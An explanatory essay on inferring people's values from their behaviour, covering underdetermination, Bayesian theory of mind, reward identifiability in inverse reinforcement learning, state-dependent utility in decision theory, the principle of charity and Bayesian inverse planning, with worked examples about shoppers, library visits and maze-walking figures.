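# Inferring what people value from what they do: underdetermination and Bayesian theory of mind

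## One choice, many explanations

Economists, psychologists and designers of AI systems cannot directly observe what people value, so they infer it, largely from what people do. But different combinations of wants, beliefs and errors can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot show which combination caused it. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. One way to deal with it is Bayesian theory of mind, which models how wants and beliefs together lead people to act, then works backwards from an action to the combinations that best explain it.

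Suppose that a shopper, Ben, takes a can of anchovies from a supermarket shelf. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), gives this example and two explanations for it. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and wrongly believe that the can contains it. Other explanations also fit. Ben may dislike fish and be shopping for a friend who loves it. He may want the can to keep screws in. Or he may have picked up the wrong item while looking at his phone, in which case his choice doesn't reflect a desire for anchovies or anything else about the can.

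At the shelf these explanations are indistinguishable. They come apart later, and they call for different kinds of help.

| Why Ben took the can | What he probably does next | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| He likes anchovies | Eats them and buys more | Keeping anchovies in stock |
| He mistook the can for tuna | Gets a surprise on opening it, and reads the label next time | Pointing out the mistake before he pays |
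| He is buying for a friend | Gives the can away | Advice on what the friend likes |
| He wants the can itself | Empties it and keeps the tin; sardines would have done as well | An empty tin of the same size |
| He grabbed it by accident | Puts it back if he notices | A word in time, and nothing afterwards |

Some explanations of a choice predict the same behavior for a long time. A man who likes anchovies and a man who buys them every week for a friend could have identical till receipts for years. An observer would have to see who eats the anchovies to tell the two men apart.

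Even infants seem to take the reason for an act into account when they help. In *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) had an adult hang up towels in front of 14-month-olds. Sometimes he dropped a clothespin by accident and reached for it without success, and sometimes he threw it down on purpose. The infants handed it back more often after the accident, and the result was the same with a dropped marker. Most of the help came within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child, though his outstretched arm may have served as a request. When his goal was harder to read, as when he bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full, the 14-month-olds helped no more often than in the comparison condition.

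A second experiment, by Buttelmann and his colleagues, varied what the adult believed. As *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (Buttelmann, 2017) describes it, an experimenter put a toy in one of two boxes. An assistant then moved it to the other box, either while the experimenter watched or while he was out of the room. In both cases the experimenter then tried to open the first box, which was now empty. The 18-month-olds tended to open the box with the toy if the experimenter had missed the move, but more often went to the empty box if he had seen it, apparently supposing he had some other reason to want it open.

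Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Actions do not speak louder than words* that later studies have at least partly reproduced this result, but that its meaning is disputed. Priewasser and colleagues added a condition in which the experimenter tugged at a third box that had never held anything, so a false belief about the toy's location could not explain the tug. Infants still fetched the toy. They may have worked out what the experimenter wanted without considering his beliefs, so their own behaviour has more than one explanation.

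### Weighing the explanations

In these models, a desire is a way a person wants the world to be, and a belief is a way the person takes it to be. Neither produces an action alone. Ben would reach for the can if he wanted anchovies and read the label correctly, but he would equally reach for it if he wanted tuna and misread the label. An observer who revises their guess about his belief therefore has to revise their guess about his desire. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute such states to someone and use them to explain what the person does. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, trace the term to Premack and Woodruff, who wanted to find out whether a chimpanzee had this ability.

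Bayesian theory of mind treats each explanation as a hypothesis with a probability. The prior is the probability an observer gives it before seeing the action. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the hypothesis that he wants to eat them starts low, and de Font-Reaulx notes that such knowledge is evidence of a mistake. The likelihood is the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true. Someone who loves anchovies would very probably take them; someone who wants tuna would take them only after misreading the label, which is plausible if the two cans look alike and far-fetched if they do not. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the observer has seen the action, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the other two multiplied together:

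P(explanation | action) ∝ P(action | explanation) × P(explanation)

If two explanations make Ben's action equally likely, seeing the action doesn't change the prior odds between them. An observer may still hold a confident opinion about Ben, but that confidence comes from what the observer assumed beforehand.

To get a likelihood, the observer needs a theory of how people act. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) uses a principle of rationality, under which people tend to choose sensible means to what they want, given what they believe. Inverse planning is reasoning backwards from an action to the goals and beliefs under which a planner would have chosen it. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to people moving about a space, jointly inferring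 what a person wants, believes and can see.

What we can infer from a choice also depends on the options available. If the shop had sold out of tuna, we couldn't tell from Ben's choice whether he prefers anchovies to tuna. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, account for this in a system that reads logs of Amazon shopping sessions. For each click, the system reconstructs what else was on the page, and a language model then writes several competing explanations of the click. They use a language model instead of an exact calculation because nobody can compute the probability of every sentence that might describe a shopper's beliefs.

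Models that compute desires usually express them as a reward function, a numerical description of how much an agent values each outcome or step. (For a single choice, the usual word is utility.) In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The numbers are convenient, but de Font-Reaulx points out that they leave out reasons. Suppose Miriam gets a flu shot. Such a system may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she wants to avoid the flu and believes the shot will help. Although the system predicted her behaviour correctly, it would have no basis for inferring that she cares about avoiding the flu.

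### Goals, preferences and values

"What Ben wants" may refer to a momentary goal, a stable preference, or a value he would endorse. A momentary goal is the purpose of a particular action, such as getting tuna for tonight's salad. A stable preference shows up across occasions, as when Ben regularly chooses tuna over anchovies. A value he would endorse is one he would stand by after thinking it over. Ben might believe that he ought to give up fish because trawling damages the sea, yet keep buying it every week.

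Writers on AI often don't distinguish between these. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably throughout the literature, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that researchers seldom explicitly address the difference between values and preferences. A paper's vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to what its method infers. De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for any desire or preference a person has, whether or not the person is glad to have it. Other researchers use "preference" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, which is close to endorsement.

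Most models in this field infer momentary goals and stable preferences because people's actions are evidence about both. Ben's goal and his taste in fish, for example, each change what he is likely to do. A value he endorses but never acts on doesn't affect what he does in the shop, so an observer can infer it only with a further theory of how people fall short of their own standards, or from evidence other than his shopping.

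*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to inferring preferences from choices. Preferences inferred this way mix people's values with impulse purchases, addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships looks the same from outside whether the motive is ambition or other people's expectations. Economists have tried to correct for this, for instance by excluding choices that people make under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must first decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and that a ranking of preferences provides no basis for deciding. That seems right, and it means that the results depend partly on the researcher's own judgement about what is good for people. Excluding some choices can still be worthwhile, since few people would object to leaving out those of an addict who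 asks for help.

### Predicting well and learning the wrong aim

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with what people value. Nobody has managed to write human values down in full, so much of the work tries to learn them from people's choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that inverse reinforcement learning shares an assumption with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's choices between answers. Both treat people as if they approximately maximised a reward function, which the system can then recover. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that behaviour shows what an agent values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020)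 doubts that revealed preferences should have much authority over what an AI system does. He also notes that they give reliable information only about choices people meet in real life.

The danger is that a system may predict behaviour accurately but be wrong about the aim behind it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. The usual model assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Daily smoking does not look like a random slip, so the model infers that this person values smoking and correctly predicts that they will smoke tomorrow. A model in which the smoker wants to quit but keeps giving in makes the same prediction, so its accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model. De Font-Reaulx describes another smoker, who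 is content to smoke only because of a false belief that it does little harm. That person might buy as many packets a week as the first. An assistant trying to help would need to offer the first smoker support in quitting, but start by telling the second about the harms of smoking. Simply reordering cigarettes would fail the first smoker, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it would also fail the second.

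Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, make the same point with an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has been managing it by buying only small bags. The pantry observes that Doritos disappear whenever they are in the house, and the bags get larger. A longer record of the owner's eating would improve the pantry's forecasts, and the forecasts were never what was wrong. What it lacks is an account of how a state of mind turns into eating. (For some rival explanations, there are proofs that no amount of behaviour could decide between them.)

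The pantry is fictional, but Kleinberg et al. also report an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the algorithm that orders a user's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from friends of their own race and of other races about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure appeared to increase the bias. Both findings fit the view that the feed had learned from habitual, half-attentive clicking better than the view that users were hiding a bias from the researchers.

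Some recent systems try to infer people's reasons as well as their behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that copies her habits will go on doing the homework. The paper's system connects observations from several days of computer use, looks for tensions and recurring patterns among them, and proposes motives, such as a love of learning that other commitments keep crowding out. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored its conclusions higher than an earlier method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Twelve people then let an assistant based on the system observe their computers for at least four days. They rated its proposed actions as better at meeting their underlying needs than those of a comparison assistant,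 and as no less useful in the moment. This is decent evidence that guesses about motive can make an assistant more helpful. It is weaker evidence that the guesses were true, because people often struggle to put their own motives into words, as Zhao and colleagues stress, and may accept an explanation because it flatters them.

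## Why the same behaviour fits many sets of values and beliefs

Some rival explanations of a choice can never be told apart, however long the observer watches. The simplest cases arise even when the agent has only true beliefs and plans perfectly, so the observer just has to work out what the agent wants.

### When only the rewards are unknown

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process, which specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A discount factor, gamma (γ), multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The discounted rewards along a path add up to its return, and a perfect planner maximises the expected return.

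Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which reward functions an observer could never tell apart, even with unlimited data. For a given source of data, such as a record of everything an agent does, they group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. This grouping is the source's invariance partition. A learning method can at best identify the right group. The data fit every reward function in that group equally well, so which one the method selects depends on how the method works.

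Each use of a reward function also has an invariance partition, which groups together the reward functions that would lead to the same result in that use. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if any two reward functions that the data cannot separate are in the same group. For example, if every reward function that fits Ben's shopping would lead a robot to fetch him the same tin, the robot's owner doesn't need to know which of them is true.

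The simplest case is positive scaling, where multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves a perfect planner's choices unchanged. A shopper who values tuna at 2 and anchovies at 1 buys the same tins as one who values them at 200 and 100. An observer can still predict what either shopper will buy, but if both want the last tin, the observer can't tell from their choices who wants it more.

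A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it fits anything an agent might do. This is an extreme case, but it shows how little a record of behaviour may rule out. Skalse and colleagues, citing Ng and Russell (2000), exclude such cases by assuming that the agent takes each of the best actions in a given state at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. This is an assumption about how the agent breaks ties, and its behaviour cannot confirm it.

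Potential shaping is less obvious. Let Ben's trip have three states: he is at the shelf, then at the counter, then at home, where the trip ends. Gamma is 0.9. Carrying the can to the counter is a chore, with a reward of −1, and taking it home has a reward of 5. The return is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Now give each state a number, called its potential and written Φ: 0 for the shelf, 10 for the counter and 0 for home. Potential shaping turns the old reward function R1 into a new one, R2, by the rule

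R2(s,a,s') = R1(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s is the state Ben leaves, a is his action and s' is the state he reaches. The step to the counter now has a reward of −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8, and the step home has a reward of 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −5. The return is 8 + 0.9 × (−5), which is 3.5 again.

The same cancellation happens on any path. The potential adds an amount when Ben enters a state and subtracts the same amount, equally discounted, when he leaves. Only the potential of his starting point remains, and that is the same for every path he could take from there. The order of his options and the gaps between them therefore stay the same. Suppose that at the counter Ben could instead walk out with nothing, for a reward of 0 under R1. Taking the can home is better by 5. Under R2, walking out has a reward of −10 and taking the can home −5, so the gap is still 5.

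Yet R1 and R2 seem to describe different people. Under R1 Ben dislikes the trip to the counter and enjoys his fish. Under R2 he loves arriving at the counter, perhaps because he likes the cashier, and dislikes going home, especially without fish. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which courses of action are best, so an observer who wants to predict Ben, or to shop in his place, can ignore the difference. The difference does matter to an assistant that tries to judge where Ben is better off. His return from the shelf onwards is 3.5 under both functions, but from the counter onwards it is 5 under R1 and −5 under R2. Going by those figures, moving him straight to the counter would help him under R1 but harm him under R2.

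When an action has uncertain results, we can also shift reward from one possible result to another and still fit the same behaviour. Suppose the shop sells dented tins without labels, half of them anchovies and half tuna, and Ben keeps buying them. His purchases are evidence of what such a tin is worth to him on average, say 2, but they do not show whether anchovies are worth 4 to him and tuna 0, the reverse, or 2 each. Skalse and colleagues call this shift S'-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the state that follows an action. It keeps the action's average reward the same and allows any reward for results that cannot happen.

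While the mix in the tins stays the same, the average is all that an observer needs. But suppose that the supplier changes and nine tins in ten now hold tuna. An unlabelled tin is worth 0.4 to the Ben who likes anchovies and 3.6 to the Ben who likes tuna, and the old purchases give no clue which he is. Skalse and colleagues prove something stronger. If the probabilities that follow an action change, then for any number whatever there is a reward function that fits all the old behaviour and makes that number the action's new average. To make the new tins worth 100 to Ben, for instance, we need only suppose that he values tuna at 124.5 and anchovies at −120.5. Nobody would believe this of him, but the disbelief comes from what we know about people and fish and not from his purchases. (The proof needs rewards that vary with what follows an action. If reward depends only on the state and the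 action, S'-redistribution disappears.)

An agent who makes mistakes can reveal more about its values than one who always chooses best. Under softmax choice, better actions are more likely but not certain, and a parameter called beta sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. With beta at 1, a shopper who values tuna at 2 and anchovies at 1 takes the tuna about 73 per cent of the time. Doubling both values raises the figure to 88 per cent. How often the shopper picks anchovies is therefore evidence of how much more they value tuna, and an observer can detect scaling if they already know beta (doubling the values and halving beta would leave the figure at 73 per cent). The choices still don't reveal potential shaping or S'-redistribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result about shaping to both econometrics and machine learning, and stresses that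 it holds however rich the data are. Researchers in both fields get a single answer only by adopting a normalisation, a convention that fixes some of the numbers in advance.

Much the same is true when people compare pieces of behaviour instead of acting. Skalse and colleagues show that if people's errors follow the softmax pattern, unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur. Error-free comparisons determine less, because they give only a ranking. Knowing that Ben ranks tuna above sardines and sardines above anchovies does not tell us whether he would swap a tin of sardines for an even chance of tuna or anchovies.

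For someone who wants to compute the best course of action in the environment where the data came from, most of this ambiguity is harmless, and error-free comparisons are the notable exception. That is a reassuring result, but a limited one. It assumes unlimited data, and an agent who chooses exactly as the observer's model supposes. It also covers only the old environment, whereas people who build assistants usually want them to cope with new ones. (Watching an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues note, citing Amin, Jiang and Singh.)

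### When beliefs are unknown as well

So far we have assumed that the observer knows everything the agent believes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, drop that assumption with the case of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library one Sunday morning and finds it locked. Presumably he wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed, and have needed the book so badly that a slim chance was worth the walk. This second explanation would be more plausible if he had gone at midnight on Saturday than at noon on Tuesday. And if he arrives after hours with a book that is due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be going there to return the book in the drop box.

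A stronger desire can offset a weaker belief. Suppose walking to the library has a disutility of 1 for Harold. An optimistic Harold thinks the library has a 0.6 chance of being open and values the book at 2, so he expects to gain 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 by going. A desperate Harold thinks the chance is only 0.06 but values the book at 20, so he expects to gain 0.06 × 20 − 1, which is also 0.2. Both set out. Making the walk longer would not separate them, because each turns back once the disutility passes 1.2. But anyone who wants to help Harold needs to know which one he is. A list of opening hours would help the optimistic Harold, but the desperate Harold already suspects the library is closed and needs the book itself.

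We could tell the optimistic Harold from the desperate one by asking how far he would walk if he knew that the library was open. The optimistic Harold would accept a walk twice as long as the present one, and the desperate Harold would accept one twenty times as long. But even this test fails for a third Harold, whom we can construct using a general method.

Let s stand for a way the world might be, p(s) for the probability that an agent gives it, and u(s,a) for the utility of action a if the world is that way. An agent who maximises expected utility ranks actions by the sum of p(s)u(s,a) over all s. Now pick any other probabilities q(s), so long as q is positive wherever p is, and replace each utility u(s,a) by p(s)u(s,a)/q(s). In the new sum each term is

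q(s) × p(s)u(s,a)/q(s) = p(s)u(s,a)

so the q's cancel and the total for every action is what it was. The agent with the new beliefs and the new utilities makes the same choice as the old one from any set of actions. An agent who chooses by softmax even makes the same mistakes equally often.

We can apply the recipe to the optimistic Harold by lowering his probability that the library is open from 0.6 to 0.06. Everything that happens to him if it is open, including the walk, now matters ten times as much, and everything that happens if it is closed matters less than half as much. We can call this version the changeable Harold, because how much he minds the walk depends on whether the library is open.

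| | Optimistic Harold | Desperate Harold | Changeable Harold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the library is open | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Worth of the book | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of the walk if it is open | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of the walk if it is closed | 1 | 1 | about 0.43 |
| Expected gain from going | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Longest walk he would accept if sure that it is open | 2 times the present one | 20 times | 2 times |

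The changeable Harold does everything the optimistic one does, although he thinks the library is almost certainly closed. New evidence won't make them act differently if they use the same likelihoods, because Bayes' rule then multiplies their probabilities by the same numbers and the q's cancel as before. We could tell the desperate Harold from the optimistic one because each of them minds the walk just as much whatever he finds, which gave us a fixed measure of the book's worth that we don't have for the changeable Harold.

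### Savage's assumption and Mr Smith's bets

Decision theory has in effect dismissed cases like the changeable Harold. In 1954 Leonard Savage set out conditions on a person's preferences among acts. Anyone who meets them chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, with a single probability for each event and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. This seems to let an observer infer beliefs from bets. But it relies on Savage's assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state of the world, which rules out the state-dependent utilities that the recipe needs.

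The assumption is reasonable for walks to the library, but much less so when people bet on something they care about. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through a case that the mathematician Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill, and an operation will either cure her or kill her. Suppose Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets on the operation what he really thinks of her chances. But money may not be worth the same to Mr Smith if she dies.

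Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of living, and that if she died he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. A pound that he receives if she lives contributes 1/2 × 1 to his expected utility, and a pound that he receives if she dies contributes 1/2 × 1/2. He therefore bets exactly like a man who values a pound the same whether she lives or dies and thinks she has a two-thirds chance of living. A decision theorist using Savage's method would tell Mrs Smith that her husband puts her chances at two-thirds, and she might agree to the operation because of it. If her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would bet nothing on it, and the theorist would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. His preferences meet all of Savage's conditions in both cases, so the theorist has no warning that anything is wrong.

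Other reactions to being widowed can lead Mr Smith to violate Savage's conditions. Suppose he would become more cautious about money, so that a sum x would be worth only its square root to him. He is offered a prize of 100 and can bet either on his wife's death, to which he gives a probability of a half, or on an event with a probability of a tenth that can happen only if she lives. He picks the less likely event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. If the prize is only 9, he bets on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. Savage's conditions forbid this switch, since someone who simply bets on the likelier event would make the same choice for either prize. Baccelli also imagines a Mr Smith who would turn ascetic if widowed and find money a burden. He would rather bet on something impossible than on his wife's death, which violates another of the conditions.

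The conditions guarantee that an observer can describe someone's preferences with a utility that ignores the state, but not that the description is true. The economist Edi Karni has long made this point with algebra much like the recipe above. An observer can divide the utilities in each state by any positive number, multiply that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that the probabilities are not unique, then offer economic reasons for treating one set as the person's beliefs. That seems an honest approach, but anyone who accepts their reasons is still choosing among descriptions that fit the behaviour equally well.

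The rival descriptions agree on what Mr Smith will do, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the only aim is to predict his behaviour. It does matter when one person's beliefs are to be combined with another's values. The economist Drèze gives a medical example. People often hold that a medical decision should rest on the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities, which requires first separating each person's probabilities from that person's utilities. An assistant that knows more than its user is in a similar position. It should use its own beliefs about the library and Harold's wish for the book, but Harold's choices alone reveal only the product of his belief and his wish.

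Drèze thinks an observer can sometimes separate probability from utility. He describes a sailor who wants to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The sailor may miss the storm, meet it and suffer minor damage, or meet it and lose his mast. His bets on these outcomes reveal only products of probability and utility. But he can take on a volunteer crew, which makes minor damage more likely and losing the mast less likely by the same amount. Suppose an observer offers him one sum to be paid after minor damage and another to be paid after losing the mast, and adjusts the two until the offer is worth as much to him with a crew as without. This can happen only if the first sum adds as much utility after minor damage as the second adds after losing the mast. The observer can then compare the utility of money after the two outcomes, and use the sailor's ordinary bets to work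 out how likely he thinks each outcome is.

A crew cannot affect the storm itself, so Drèze uses the weather forecast for that case. If the weather office gives even odds that tomorrow's forecast will predict that the storm will miss the ship, and the sailor accepts that figure, then any unevenness in his bets on the forecast must come from a difference in what money is worth to him in safety and in danger. This inference needs the published figure, because new evidence without a known probability would leave us where we were with the changeable Harold.

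Complete separation requires enough of these shifts to vary the probability of every outcome independently, which Drèze concedes will seldom be possible. The method also assumes that taking on a crew does not change how much the sailor minds losing his mast. If company would make the loss easier to bear, the exchange rate is wrong. The method therefore replaces a sweeping assumption about values with a narrower, more believable one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. For instance, it would help to ask Mr Smith how he would bet if he knew the odds were even, but we would then be relying on what he says rather than on his behaviour.

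### Charity

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis considers a case without even the bets. An observer knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, but nothing about his mind. The observer must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wants to know how far the physical facts about a person settle the mental ones, and by what constraints. He is not recommending a method. He thinks the constraints come from common sense about how people work, and he lists six. Four concern Karl's language, and the other two bear directly on Harold.

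Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires have to give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic terms, Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of all the things he could have done, or be among the highest. This rules out a Harold who wants to stay in bed and believes he can, but it doesn't distinguish among the three Harolds in the table, who all gain 0.2 by walking.

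The Principle of Charity narrows the possibilities further. In its crude form, it requires the observer to assume, as far as possible, that Karl shares the observer's beliefs and desires. Lewis prefers a version that allows for their different lives. Some common way of learning from evidence should lead each of them to roughly the beliefs they hold, given what they have seen. Likewise, some common stock of basic values should yield each person's desires when combined with that person's beliefs. Suppose Harold has seen the library open on every other day of the week and has never read the notice about Sundays. The principle then favours the optimistic Harold, because the desperate Harold needs an unusual reason to want a book that much and the changeable Harold has values that hardly anyone shares.

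Donald Davidson arrived at the principle of charity by studying how we interpret language. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the circular problem he faced. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to find out what a sentence means, but needs to know what the sentence means to find out what the speaker believes. Davidson noticed that we can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before we know what it means. If we then hold belief fixed by assuming that most of what the speaker holds true is true, we can start to work out meanings by matching sentences with the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them.

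Davidson later brought desire into the scheme. The interpreter starts with the speaker's preferences about which sentences should be true, uses decision theory to derive degrees of belief and desire from them, and applies charity to work out what the sentences mean. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell explains that he came to regard desire as the most basic attitude in interpretation, and thought we could understand someone only if we shared many of their values as well as many of their beliefs. On this view, we can make sense of a disagreement about values only if we agree about much else.

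Lewis thought Davidson's early method relied too heavily on language. He preferred to start with everything Karl does, treating speech as just more behaviour. He would use rationalization and charity together to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, and only then interpret his words. Lewis's approach is closer to what an observer of Ben or Harold does, since neither of them has said anything.

Davidson and Lewis also disagreed about what to conclude if several interpretations survive. Davidson was fairly relaxed about it and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison suits positive scaling well but Harold's case badly, because interpretations that disagree about whether he thinks the library is open differ in more than their units. Lewis accepted that some cases are indeterminate, such as the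 confused desires of a compulsive thief, where no interpretation meets all the constraints and several do about equally well. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both meet them perfectly. He wrote that if anyone proved they could, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

*Radical Interpretation* offers no argument for this last claim, which Lewis calls a credo. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021) argues against the optimism behind it. Both Lewis and Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which, as Jeffrey knew, preferences fix only the products of probability and utility. Suppose Karla hopes for a successful career. She may well think she is more likely to have a successful career and see it snow in Copenhagen than to have a successful career and see it snow in London. But nobody could establish this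 from her preferences, even if those preferences met all of Jeffrey's conditions.

The paper reviews the known repairs and finds a problem with each. Savage's theory yields unique probabilities, but only for people who have preferences about acts with the same consequence in every possible state. Such an act would have to turn out the same whether a meteorite wiped out humanity or humanity lasted another 200,000 years, and no real person could be offered that choice. Another repair adds facts about which of two things Karla thinks is more likely. That works, but an interpreter who has only her behaviour to go on has no access to those facts. A third adds preferences among conditional statements. For example, Karla may prefer that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine, rather than that if there is beef there will be beer. We cannot offer her a choice between these conditionals,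 only between meals such as chicken with wine and beef with beer.

These objections are serious for anyone who hopes to prove that the physical facts about a person, plus a few principles, entail one correct interpretation. They matter less to an observer who only needs a probable interpretation. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Harold is also one of many students, and an observer who knows others knows roughly how much they want library books and how often they check the opening hours. That observer can conclude that Harold probably isn't desperate without having to prove that he couldn't be.

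The problem with charity is that it relies on the observer's own standard. Lewis anticipated this objection and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply, since an observer has to start somewhere, but it is more convincing when the person observed is much like the observer. An observer who detests anchovies and applies the crude version of the principle will conclude week after week that Ben has misread the label. Lewis's improved principle allows for acquired tastes, such as his example of raw eel, provided that the observer looks into how the person came by them.

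## How Bayesian inverse planning works

Bayesian inverse planning uses probabilities where Lewis stated his constraints on interpreting Karl in words. It replaces the Rationalization Principle with a model that gives the probability of each action for a person with particular beliefs and desires. It replaces charity with a prior over those beliefs and desires, plus an assumption that people update their beliefs sensibly when they see something new. An observer can then calculate how strongly an action favours one interpretation over another.

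Most of the computation goes into the forward model, which predicts a person's behaviour from their beliefs and desires. The observer runs this model once for each hypothesis. The simplest version assumes that the person knows everything about their surroundings.

### Inferring a goal from a path

In 2009 Baker and colleagues modelled figures moving through small mazes towards one of three marked points, A, B or C. Each figure knows the whole layout, so the observer has to infer only its goal. The model is a Markov decision process whose state consists of the layout and the figure's position. The figure can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall blocks the way. A step north, south, east or west costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2 because it covers more ground. Staying still also costs 1, since otherwise a figure could dawdle for free. The costs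 stop once the figure reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The prior covers the goals possible in this maze. For each goal, the observer works out how much effort every route to it would take, then uses this to calculate the likelihood, which is how probable the observed movements would be if the figure had that goal.

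Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between the figure and two possible goals, A and B. Reaching A takes 10 steps round the end of the wall and 11 through the gap. Reaching B takes 12 steps round the end and 9 through the gap. If the figure sets off round the end, the observer should favour A, because that is the shorter route to A but the longer route to B. If the wall had no gap, the figure would have to go round the end to reach either goal, so the observer couldn't infer from the same movement which one it wanted. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference that a figure heading for B would have taken the short cut if there was one.

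How strongly the observer should favour A depends on how often figures take poor routes. If they never did, one step in the wrong direction would rule out a goal for good. The model instead uses softmax choice, under which the probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a'))

Here Q(a) is the expected value of taking action a and planning well from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions. With only two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their values. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. When β is 5 and the gap is 1, it picks the better option more than 99 per cent of the time.

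If beta is 1 in the maze and we treat the route as a single choice, a figure heading for A goes round the end with probability 0.73, because that route is better by 1. A figure heading for B does so with probability 0.05, because that route is worse by 3. If we leave C aside and start with A and B equally likely, seeing the figure go round the end raises the probability that it is heading for A from 0.5 to 0.94. The full model applies softmax at every step, so the evidence builds up square by square.

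The observer can also predict what the figure will do next by averaging the predictions for each goal, weighted by that goal's current probability. Suppose the figure next starts from a spot where it would turn left with probability 0.9 if it wanted A and 0.2 if it wanted B. The observer should expect a left turn with probability 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.86.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same rule and notes that the rule can account for non-systematic departures from the best plan. The rule treats a wrong turn as a random slip, and worse slips are less likely. A regular lapse, like that of the smoker who wants to quit, doesn't fit this pattern.

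### Adding beliefs

The figures in these mazes can't be wrong about where anything is. To model people who can be wrong, Baker and colleagues in 2011 used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that plans while uncertain about the state of the world. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a POMDP as the simpler model plus a set of possible observations and a function linking each state to what the agent observes there. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

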